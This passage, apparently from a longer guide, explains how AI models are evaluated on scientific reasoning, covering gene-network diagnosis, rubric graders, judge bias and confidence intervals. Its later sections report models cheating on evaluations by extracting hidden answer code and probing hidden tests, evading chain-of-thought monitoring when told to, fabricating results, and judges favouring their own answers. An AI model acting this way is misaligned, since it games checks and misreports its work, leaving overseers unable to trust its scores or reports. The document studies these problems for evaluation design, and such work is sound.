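The evaluator can test interpretation by keeping the rates but changing which tubes are labelled as treated. Suppose the two day 2 tubes at 380 µM in the original table swap labels. The substance now seems to halve the rate at low substrate and double it at high substrate, which fits neither type of inhibition. A model that still answers "noncompetitive" didn't get that answer from the labelled data. A table this small needs a deliberate swap, since a random shuffle could easily leave the labels unchanged.

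Shuffling the group labels in a large dataset also catches models that find effects in noise. If an analyst compares 20,000 genes between two groups using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 1,000 genes will seem to differ even when the labels are random. A model that presents those genes as a discovery would probably report false discoveries from the real labels too.

### What if the experts disagree?

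Experts often analyse the same data in different ways, so a test with a single answer key can mark competent work as wrong. Phylo had senior scientists from pharmaceutical companies attempt 15 analysis tasks, and graded each step instead of only the result. They scored 68.5, compared with 48.5 for junior scientists. The senior scientists may have lost some points for mistakes and others for reasonable choices that the grading scheme didn't allow.

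One solution is to prescribe the method. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and told them which tools, settings and filters to use. A program then compared 138 results, such as tables of gene activity, with those in the papers. Agents don't lose points for choosing a different valid method, but the test doesn't measure whether they can choose one themselves. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the answer key includes any errors in the original papers.

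GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 48% of results per task close enough to pass. The pass mark, a similarity score of 0.80, may be too strict. Experts rated 25 results, and the pass mark is the average score of those they considered equivalent in meaning to the published ones. If acceptable results average 0.80, a good number of them will score lower and fail.

Another solution is to accept more than one answer. BixBench accepts a range for some questions. A question writer could set such a range by having several experts analyse the data independently. If they put an enzyme's Km at 55, 60 and 66 µM, any value from 55 to 66 µM could count as correct.

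If one expert answers "competitive" and another answers "noncompetitive", the answer key shouldn't accept both, because it would then reward any guess. The question writer has to find out why the experts disagree. If one of them overlooked the day 2 controls, the key can stay. If both analyses are sound, the correct answer is that the type of inhibition can't be determined from the data.

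## How can reasoning about mechanisms be tested?

Suppose the inhibitor has cut the chemist's reaction rate from 50 to 25 at 20 µM substrate, and the chemist only wants the old rate back. Doubling the amount of enzyme doubles Vmax and brings the rate back to 50 whether the inhibitor is competitive or noncompetitive, so the chemist can fix the problem without knowing which type it is.

A chemist who is wrong about how an inhibitor works can mispredict the reaction rate when conditions change. With the constants from the earlier enzyme item, the rate at 380 µM substrate is 95 without the inhibitor. With the inhibitor and twice the enzyme, the rate is again 95 if the inhibitor is noncompetitive, but about 173 if it is competitive, because substrate at that concentration keeps most of the inhibitor out of the active site.

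An evaluator who only checks whether the fix works at 20 µM can't tell whether a model has the right explanation. The evaluator has to score the explanation separately, and collect it before the model learns whether its fix worked. Otherwise the model can work backwards from a successful fix to a cause that would account for it.

### Twenty invented genes and one fault

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) scored fixes and explanations separately in simulated gene networks. Each network has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals that act on some of the genes, and three traits that the model can measure. The researchers invented all the names, so a model can't recall anything useful about them. They also planted one fault in each network, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always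 on. The fault pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range.

The model isn't shown the wiring. It can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block genes, raise or lower their activity, or switch on signals, and then read the three traits. Before it can test a rescue, an intervention meant to bring the traits back to normal, it has to name the faulty component and the type of fault. It can't revise this diagnosis. Seven models each worked on 60 networks, 20 at each of three levels of difficulty, for a total of 420 sessions.

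These are the scores on the 20 medium-difficulty networks:

| Agent | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

Every model did better at rescue than at diagnosis, even though the diagnosis score gives half credit for naming the right component but the wrong type of fault. With only twenty networks, the scores are imprecise, and Opus's 55% has a margin of error of 24 points either way. But for four of the seven models, the confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap.

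*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the simulator, gives an example of this. After 21 experiments, Opus 4.6 concluded that gene G012 was stuck at high activity. It then blocked G012, and all the traits returned to normal. But the real fault was that a different gene, G018, was stuck at low activity, and blocking G012 had only compensated for it.

Rescue also seems to need little understanding in these networks. The model is given the healthy ranges and is shown the traits after every experiment, so if blocking a gene brings a trait back into range, it can block that gene again later. The simple program rescued 70% of the networks and diagnosed 10%. A high rescue score is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified the cause, though part of the gap between the two scores arises because diagnosis is harder.

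The rescue scores in the table use a corrected rule. A reviewer found that the original scorer counted all healthy traits, including those that had never been abnormal, so doing nothing could earn two thirds of the credit. According to a note in *LUCA*, later fixes also affect some of its other results, so the exact figures may still change.

### Why were the diagnoses wrong?

Gogleva and colleagues first checked whether the models had explored too little. Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better, but within each model, longer sessions were no more successful. The diagnosis rate was 26% in sessions with more experiments than the model's median and 29% in the others.

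They then checked whether the experiments could have revealed the answer. Because they knew the wiring, they could simulate every possible fault and every available experiment. In 14 of the 60 networks, only the true fault fits the initial traits. In another 39, other faults also fit, but the available experiments can rule them out. In the remaining seven, no available experiment could have settled the question.

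The models also ran experiments that could rule out at least one rival fault, though not much more often than chance. These made up about 24% of their choices, compared with 19% of random choices. In the 43 networks where such an experiment existed, 91% of sessions included one before the diagnosis, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. The models typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing this evidence, so it didn't come too late to use.

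A signal that is permanently on, for example, can look just like a gene stuck at high activity. To tell them apart, the model can switch on the suspected signal and see whether anything changes. If nothing does, the signal was probably already on. *LUCA* reports that models ran this test in 36 of 56 sessions on networks with a signal fault. Only one session earned any credit for the diagnosis, and that was half credit.

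To find which step fails, the researchers took the log of one session for each of the 43 networks and cut it off just before the diagnosis. Nearly all the logs came from Opus 4.6. All seven models read the same logs under three conditions. In the easiest, they received two candidate faults and the predicted result of every experiment under each fault. In the next, they received only the two candidates. In the last, they had to name the fault without candidates. The final column shows their success in their own live sessions on the same networks.

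| Model | Candidates and predictions | Candidates only | Neither | Own session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

The models scored 88–100% when they were given the predictions, so they can find the decisive result in a long log. Their scores fell to 51–74% without the predictions, and guessing between two candidates would score 50%. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out what they would observe under each possible cause.

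That is probably part of the problem, but the supplied predictions also gave the models new information. They came from a simulator that uses the actual wiring, which the models had to infer from about 22 experiments. Several networks may fit the same 22 results, and a given fault could have different effects in each. *LUCA* acknowledges this limitation, which also affects the claim that most of the faults were identifiable. In the 14 networks where only one fault fits the initial traits, someone who knew the wiring could name the fault without running any experiments. The models diagnosed only 31% of these, about the same as in the 39 networks where more than one fault fits. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in learning the wiring rather than in choosing between causes.

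Nobody has measured how well a perfect reasoner could do from the logs alone. Qwen's results suggest that it would score well above 50%, because Qwen named the exact fault in 77% of cases without being given any candidates. Strangely, Qwen was right only 53% of the time when it had just two candidates to choose from. A shortcut might explain the 77%. The logs show which genes Opus kept returning to, and those genes may be more likely to be involved in the fault. A missing-input control would test this by deleting the results and leaving only the list of experiments. If a model can still name the fault, it is relying on Opus's choice of experiments rather than on the data.

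The models were also poor at recognising when a result could not distinguish between two causes. In separate questions about a single experiment, six of the seven were almost perfect when the result clearly favoured one cause. When the two causes predicted nearly the same result, the models answered "undetermined" only 30–53% of the time. They usually picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer to the result, although the prompt told them how much noise to expect.

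All seven models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores may not hold for those.

### Does testing in both directions help?

Models made the correct diagnosis in 71% of sessions where they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, compared with 4% where they had pushed it in only one direction. Each group contains 156 sessions, and the difference appears in all seven models.

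These figures don't show that telling models to test everything in both directions would help. The groups depend on what the model did to the *true* cause, which it didn't know at the time. A model that already suspects the right gene will tend to test it again. The suspicion then leads to both the second test and the correct diagnosis, and the second test may add little. A model that tests the wrong gene in both directions doesn't count towards the 71%.

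The differences between models fit this explanation. DeepSeek V3 tested 43% of its targets in both directions and Opus 4.6 only 20%, yet Opus diagnosed more than twice as many faults. Success seems to depend on whether the model chooses the right gene for its second test. The second test could still be useful, since a gene stuck at high activity should respond when the model blocks it but not when the model tries to raise its activity further. To measure the benefit, researchers could require the model to test its leading suspect in both directions in a random subset of sessions, and let it use the same number of experiments however it likes in the others.

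### Giving the model the whole mechanism

In the gene networks, a wrong diagnosis may result from poor reasoning or from a lack of knowledge about how the genes interact. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by describing the entire mechanism in the prompt. Its simulator uses qualitative physics, which describes quantities by sign, range and direction of change instead of exact numbers.

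For example, the rule for a water tank might be that the level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow. If water flows in and the outlet is shut, the level must rise, but if water flows both in and out at unknown rates, the level may rise, fall or stay the same. The simulator finds every possibility that the rules allow, so the answer key can distinguish what *must* happen from what only *may* happen, and a plausible story about the tank isn't enough to establish what must happen.

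The benchmark has 1,120 questions about 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal systems. Some ask whether a state or sequence of events is possible, or which changes can occur. Others ask whether one condition always leads to another, whether a repair always works, or how many steps in an explanation don't follow. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write a program to find the answer.

GPT-5.5 did best, solving 60.9% of the items, followed by o3 at 32.2%. GPT-5.5 solved 79.7% of the items about possible states but only 23.1% of those about whether one condition always leads to another. A single counterexample refutes an "always" claim, so the model has to consider every case. Its accuracy also fell from 76.1% on the simplest group of items to 38.0% on the most complex.

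The scoring makes the models look worse than they are on individual judgements. An item may require a whole list of answers, and one mistake fails the item. If a model gets each of k answers right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

chance of a fully correct item = pᵏ

On items about whether sequences of events are possible, GPT-5.5 got 89.2% of the individual answers right, but got every answer right on only 36.0% of the items. Nine independent answers, each with an 89.2% chance of being right, would all be right about 36% of the time (0.892⁹ ≈ 0.36). On the "always leads to" items, GPT-5.5 was weak even on individual answers, getting 65.6% right when giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

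Complex items also tend to have longer prompts and answers. After Gusicuma and Freitas adjusted for length across all nine models they tested, the odds of a correct answer still fell by 38% with each step up in complexity, compared with 56% before the adjustment.

A conventional program that reads the same prompts solves every item, so the models weren't missing any information. The gene-network study lacks this comparison. The program's perfect score doesn't prove that the answer keys are right, because the program uses the same rules as the simulator that produced them. As a partial check, Gusicuma and Freitas compared the rules with numerical simulations and found no contradictions in 341 situations.

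### A right result with the wrong physics

*MechReasoner* tests whether a model can apply a mechanism it has been given, but a scientist often has to propose one. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) gave this task to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent could simulate particles passing a light detector buried in ice, and it had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

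One good way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. The share is higher for muons because a muon flies in a straight line and sends a sharp flash from one short stretch of its path. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds.

None of the five agents with an open-ended prompt chose this measure. Three calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. This worked well at 10 metres from the detector, with averages of 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents attributed this to the compact electron shower producing a sharper initial flash. But Eulig counted the photons in the first nanosecond, using the agents' own data, and found that muons had the sharper flash, with a share of 37% compared with 17% for electrons.

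The agents' measure had separated the particles for a different reason. At that distance, electrons produce far more photons, so a few very late ones are likely. These lengthen the total duration, so most of the other photons fall into the first quarter of it. At 25 metres, each particle leaves only about four photons, and the measure gives 51% for both. An agent with the right explanation could have predicted that the measure would stop working at 25 metres.

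Eulig counted four such cases in 20 runs with Opus 4.6, and three in eight runs with two older Gemini models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives four in eight, probably because Eulig later reclassified a run whose result didn't hold up when he recalculated it. He classified all the runs himself, and there were only five per prompt, so the study shows that this failure occurs but not how common it is.

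With other prompts, all five agents that received the good measure used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres. Another five received background information containing a false claim about electrons, and all five rejected the claim after looking at their data. One of them then defended its own choice of measure with claims that its data contradicted. So testing whether a model rejects someone else's false claim doesn't show whether it will check its own claims.

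Eulig proposes a simple check. The evaluator uses the model's explanation to predict the result at a condition that the model didn't use to support it, then runs the simulation there. For the chemist, this would mean trying the doubled enzyme at 380 µM. The check caught four of the seven cases, and recalculating the known good measure caught the other three. Eulig designed both checks after he had identified the cases, so these results are weaker evidence that the checks work. A wrong explanation can also pass the first check if it happens to predict the right result at the new condition.

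### Changing the laws of physics

Particle physics is in the textbooks, so a model may repeat a correct explanation without having worked it out. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) makes reciting harder by altering known laws. For example, gravity might weaken with the 2.5th power of distance instead of the square, so a model that recites Newton's law would get the wrong answer. In each of the 324 tasks, which cover 12 areas of physics, the model chooses experiments and has to find the altered equation, which may be part of a larger system. Murphy notes that the altered laws still have consistent physical units, so a model can't spot the change by checking units alone.

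GPT-5 has the best score on *NewtonBench*, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper. It found the right equation in 75.9% of tasks overall but only 40.3% on complex systems. Access to code made the stronger models worse, according to the same summary. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do much better.

The benchmark controls for memorised laws, but it makes discovery easier than usual because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* points out, the model doesn't have to work out which variables matter. An equation also isn't necessarily an explanation. A model might find the correct equation for a competitive inhibitor by fitting curves, without working out that the inhibitor blocks the active site.

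*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) simulates worlds with unfamiliar forces, where a model places test particles and watches how they move. Some of the worlds contain invisible sources of force or unknown types of particle, which the model has to think of by itself. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), a model succeeds only if both its predictions and its explanation are good enough, so accurate curve fitting alone won't pass.

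A model could also do well in altered worlds by always assuming that something has been changed. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) controls for this by including one scene in which balls obey ordinary physics, alongside 14 scenes that each change a single law. A model that reports a changed law in the ordinary scene has made a false discovery.

### Do invented worlds leave out too much?

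A chemist studying an enzyme knows more at the start than someone given a black box with 20 unlabelled parts. Knowing that enzymes have active sites rules out many explanations before the first experiment and suggests which of the rest are likely. The gene-network prompts include an instruction to ignore biology, and knowledge of biology wouldn't help anyway because the networks are wired at random. A model might do badly on them and still be good at real biology, where its knowledge would help.

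Gogleva and colleagues tested whether the invented names mattered by replacing them with real human gene names. Scores barely changed, but the researchers had assigned the names at random, so knowing what a real gene does couldn't have helped. They also reversed every effect in the networks, so that genes which had raised activity now lowered it, and six of the seven models did about as well as before. Both tests covered only the prediction of new experiments in healthy networks, not diagnosis. The results suggest that models don't rely on biological knowledge when it is useless, but they are little evidence of how much it would help in a real cell.

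In the kinetic-mechanism benchmark, one Gemini model did worse when the identities of the candidate mechanisms were hidden, while another did equally well. So domain knowledge can affect performance, and how much may depend on the model. A good way to measure this effect is to give a model the same problem with different amounts of background information, which evaluators can do with the physics tasks in *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025). A model that does well only when it recognises the system may not do well on a new one.

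Evaluators can also use problems where domain knowledge helps but recalling a known answer isn't enough. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes 118 problems from ongoing research in six disciplines. The model has to find a formula that explains new observations better than the published ones do and is consistent with what scientists know about the system. The models had some success but often failed to pick the best of the formulas they came up with.

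The objection is right that a diagnosis score from an invented network doesn't predict how often a model will be right about a real cell. But the same failure also occurs in real domains. Eulig's agents worked with real physics and could use all their knowledge of it. They explained a sharp flash that wasn't there by citing the compactness of electron showers, a true fact that made the wrong explanation more convincing.

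## How are open-ended answers and reasoning graded?

If the chemist asks what a new substance does to the enzyme and how to confirm it, a good reply may take a page, and comparing it with a short answer key isn't enough. Evaluators usually grade such replies with a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. This invented rubric is for the two-day dataset in which the substance halved the rate at both substrate concentrations:

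| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Calculates Vmax and Km from the controls | 2 |
| Compares the treated tubes with controls from the same day | 2 |
| States what each type of inhibition would do to both rates | 2 |
| Concludes that the substance is a noncompetitive inhibitor | 2 |
| Proposes another experiment and predicts its result under each type | 2 |

A model that guesses "noncompetitive" and writes nothing else gets 2 points out of 10, but one that does everything else properly and names the wrong type gets 8. Most people would consider 8 a good mark, even though the chemist gets the wrong answer. The author can prevent this by requiring a correct conclusion for a pass.

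### Ten points and a pass mark

The Research track of *FrontierScience* has 60 public tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Wang and colleagues intended each task to take a researcher at least three to five hours. Every task has a ten-point rubric, and an answer needs at least seven points to count as a success. A judge model, GPT-5, reads the task, the rubric and the answer, comments on each criterion and returns a total. It is instructed to treat the rubric as correct even where its own assessment differs. This keeps that assessment out of the marking, but any mistake in the rubric carries over into the scores.

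The rubric can also penalise a good answer for leaving out something the task didn't ask for. One chemistry task is about a new conducting polymer and why chemists make it in two stages. To earn a third of a point, the answer must explain that the method controls the length of the polymer chains and explicitly contrast this with older methods such as Ziegler–Natta polymerisation. A chemist could explain the control well without thinking to mention Ziegler–Natta.

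GPT-5.2's 25% is the share of its attempts that earned at least seven points, so an answer with six points counts as a failure. Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluation software, has a version of Wang and colleagues' benchmark that reports the average number of points instead. GPT-5.2 got 27.3% on that version, which the library's documentation describes as closely aligned with OpenAI's 25.2%, although one figure is an average score and the other is a pass rate. If a quarter of the answers earned at least seven points, they would contribute about 1.8 points to the average, and the failed answers would have to average 1.3 points or less to produce 27.3%. The match is more likely a coincidence, since the library's test used only 15 tasks and had GPT-5.2 grade its own answers.

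Stricter scoring can also widen the gaps between models. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 80.7% under the standard rule. Under the stricter "Complete Answer" rule, they scored 49.6% and 32.4%.

### How much can 60 tasks show?

Another 60 tasks of the same kind might have been easier or harder for GPT-5.2. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate p on n tasks,

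standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25 × 0.75/60) ≈ 5.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from 14% to 36%.

Wang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 trials. How much this reduces the standard error depends on how much GPT-5.2's success rate varies between tasks. If it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the others, repeating them adds no information and the standard error stays at 5.6 points. If it has a one-in-four chance on every task, the 1,800 attempts reduce the standard error to 1.0 point. The real figure is somewhere in between, so 5.6 points is an upper limit.

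GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 for first place. The Decoder reports about 19% for GPT-5.1, 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% for Grok 4. The repeats make these figures a fairly reliable ranking on these 60 tasks, but it is less certain that the ranking would hold on other tasks, which is what matters to someone choosing a model. If each model had received its own random set of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 could be as large as 7.5 points, slightly more than the difference.

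Comparing two models task by task is usually more precise because both face the same easy and hard tasks. But suppose one model solves 15 tasks and the other solves only 11, all among those 15. Only four tasks distinguish them. If the models were equally good, the same model would win all four one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence that one is better. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test on company data, used paired comparisons and found that Claude Opus 5.5 led each of the next three models by 7.7 to 10.0 points. It couldn't distinguish those three from one another, so they should share second place.

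### Scores on the Research track in 2026

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include *FrontierScience*. Meta published the 2026 score for its own model, Muse Spark. The other 2026 scores come from two pages on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results: *Scientific Research on FrontierScience Research track* and *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*.

| System | Score | Date |
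|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in the agent software EvoMaster | 53.3% | April 2026 |
| Muse Spark, several agents in parallel | 38% | April 2026 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 33.4% | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3% | May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in the agent software OpenClaw | 18.3% | April 2026 |

In August, *Apodex 1.1* (2026) claimed the highest score in its developer's own comparison. Its system also divides the work among several agents.

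The two GPT-5.4 scores differ by 35 points, far more than sampling error can explain. The surrounding software or the test conditions must have caused much of the gap. For example, Wang and colleagues tested models without web browsing, and a system that can search may find papers related to a task. The scores may also come from different judges. So it is hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved at these tasks since December 2025.

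### Checking the judge

Evaluators validate a judge by having experts mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's marks. Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers get the same verdict. If experts fail 84% of answers, a judge that fails 84% at random agrees with them about 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

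Here an agreement of 80% gives a κ of only about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the solution-hacking judges, which agreed with experts on 75% of solutions, κ works out to about 0.45. A second expert should mark the same sample, because a judge is unlikely to agree with the experts more than the experts agree with each other.

Wang and colleagues required the human and model totals to differ by no more than half a point. They report that the judge's marks didn't meaningfully differ from human ones, but give no agreement figures. A half-point difference is also enough to turn a fail at 6.5 into a pass.

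*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test of a judge. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own computational papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents, which knew the conditions in advance, then each carried out 15 projects and wrote them up. GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers with rubrics based on those conditions. No paper met every condition. Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case, but about its scientific quality in only around two thirds of cases. For a pass-or-fail verdict, two-thirds agreement may not be much better than chance.

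Judge errors matter more under strict grading. Suppose a paper must meet all 50 conditions in a rubric, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one. A perfect paper would then pass only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues graded each condition four times and averaged the results, which reduces random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. They also report results with a 90% threshold.

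GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents being judged. It passed the integrity rubric on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, passed on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none. The integrity rubric includes checks such as whether the numbers in a paper match the logs, which leave less room for favouritism than a judgement of quality does. Still, a second judge from another company would make Astra's lead more convincing.

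A much smaller bias could change the result of *PLE* (2026), an engineering benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 judges the rubric items and also comes first. It leads GPT-6 Astra by 49.3% to 48.3% in the only software set-up that both models ran in. Suppose a judge grades its own answers and a rival's, both models give a good answer 20% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of good answers. If it wrongly passes 12% of its own bad answers and 5% of the rival's, it scores 27.6% and the rival scores 22.0%. GPT-5 also graded its own answers in *FrontierScience*, and OpenAI was surprised that it outscored the newer GPT-5.1. Favouritism is one possible explanation, but nobody has shown that it happened.

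*Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that evidence about the honesty of agents' reports comes almost entirely from expert review or a single model judge, and that any validation covered only whole reports. According to the paper, no known study has compared a judge's integrity verdicts on individual claims with labels from people who couldn't see those verdicts. A judge can be right to reject a paper but cite a fault that doesn't exist, and checking only the overall verdict won't reveal this.

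### How can a judge be misled?

Long answers have an advantage under most rubrics because each additional statement is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, a rubric-graded medical benchmark. An evaluator can test a judge for this bias by adding a page of correct but irrelevant enzyme chemistry to an answer, having the judge grade it again, and checking that the mark stays the same.

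Fluent, assertive writing may also raise an answer's score. To check for this, the evaluator can write two versions of the same wrong answer, one that sounds certain and one that sounds hesitant. If the certain version gets more points, the evaluation rewards the errors most likely to mislead a laboratory.

The answer key can bias the judge as well. Suppose the chemist's model writes that the substance "affects the maximum rate, possibly among other things". A judge given the correct answer, "noncompetitive", may read it into that vague reply and give credit. Hiding the key avoids this, but then the judge has to solve the problem itself. A compromise is to have one judge check the reasoning without the key and a separate step compare the final answer with the key.

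Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct an error that all three share, such as when they all accept the same false statement about enzymes. Shared errors are hard to detect by comparing the models with one another, so evaluators still need experts to mark some answers.

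### Grading the steps of an investigation

Rubrics can also cover the steps an agent took to reach its answer. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, built a framework called Corral to study these steps and ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some domains, such as molecular simulation, mostly require the agent to carry out a procedure, while others require it to investigate, for example by adding reagents to a limited sample of an unknown solution to find out which metal ions it contains.

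For a balanced sample of runs, a language model labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then linked the steps that depended on one another. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for good and bad patterns:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and ignores it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
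| It revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is a share of runs, not of evidence, and apparently counts any run in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. It would therefore include an agent that used 19 results and ignored one. The 26% is also a share of all runs, including those where the agent's first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise, so it doesn't measure how often a refutation led to a revision.

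Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs in the procedural domains and in 60% of runs that required an investigation. Some of this may be harmless, since an agent following a fixed procedure doesn't have to act on every confirmation. The 60% is more worrying for the chemist. The study also compares the agents with an ideal of scientific method, and real laboratory notebooks would probably contain ignored results too.

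The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages may be quite different now. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled all the runs, including its own. In a check on 25 runs, human annotators agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with Claude on 95.7%. This suggests the labels are generally reliable, but 25 runs across three models are too few to show whether Claude labelled its own runs more favourably.

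The models with higher scores stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, but they connected the steps in much the same way as models with lower scores. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scores based on outcomes can't detect poor reasoning. These patterns may also have little to do with whether an agent gets the right answer. But the agents were unreliable on the tasks that demanded the most investigation, which counts against this interpretation. In identifying ions and working out molecular structures, their chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts was below 5%.

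The researchers also argue that a process like this can't justify the knowledge it produces. That seems right about the process itself, but the chemist can still justify an agent's conclusion by running an experiment that distinguishes it from the alternatives, so grading the process matters most when nobody will check the result.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Graders apply labels and rubrics to the text a model wrote, which may not describe how it reached its answer. In the missing-input controls, some models reasoned in detail from figures they had never received. In the study of reaction mechanisms, prompting agents through four planning steps improved their written predictions but not their success.

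OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having more control over what it writes on simple tasks and needing fewer written steps to solve problems. Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so written reasoning is probably more informative on hard problems, where the model needs it, than on easy ones.

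Researchers disagree about whether developers should use a model's written reasoning in training. Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to train models on the quality of their reasoning. METR (2026) credits OpenAI for not training against its model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to conceal its intentions. The two kinds of training have different aims, but in both, a model rewarded for text that a grader likes may learn to write that text without changing how it gets its answers.

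Grading the text is still useful. If the chemist's model derives the type of inhibition correctly from the rates, the chemist can check the derivation and rely on it, even if the model found the answer some other way. An evaluator can also compare a report with the logs. Lee and colleagues' judge did this and failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because an agent claimed work it had never done, described methods that didn't match its code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs.

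To find out whether a model used a step it wrote down, the evaluator has to change something and check whether the answer changes. For example, if the model writes that it compared the treated tubes with the day 2 controls, the evaluator can run the model again on the batch-effect version of the dataset, which differs only in those controls. If the model still answers "noncompetitive", the comparison it described didn't determine its answer.

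### How should a run count if the agent cheated?

If the enzyme is simulated, the agent might open the simulator's code and read off the type of inhibitor. Its answer would be correct, but it wouldn't have interpreted any data. The evaluator can count the run as a failure, discard it or count it as a success, and this choice can affect the agent's score more than its honest work does.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

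| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually uses the first rule. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

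The rule for counting cheating runs can change the result substantially. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks and honestly solves four, honestly fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 4/10 = 40% if cheating counts as failure, 4/7 = 57% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 7/10 = 70% if cheating counts as success. The agent's horizon is set at 50% success, so these tasks are beyond it under the first rule and within it under the other two.

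Counting cheating as failure gives a lower limit on what the agent could have done honestly, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives an upper limit. Both limits assume that the evaluator caught all the cheating. Discarding the runs with cheating gives the right answer only if the agent would have solved the discarded tasks as often as the others. Agents may well cheat more on tasks they can't solve, in which case 57% is too high. In METR's test, discarding also left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

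For the chemist, it makes sense to count runs in which the agent cheated as failures by default, because a real enzyme has no source code to open and an agent that can't find the answer honestly might invent one. R&D World reports that, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges cases of fabricated research results. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent is *able* to do should close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. Until then, the evaluator can publish the lower and upper limits together with the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

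## How is an evaluation protected from leaks and selective reporting?

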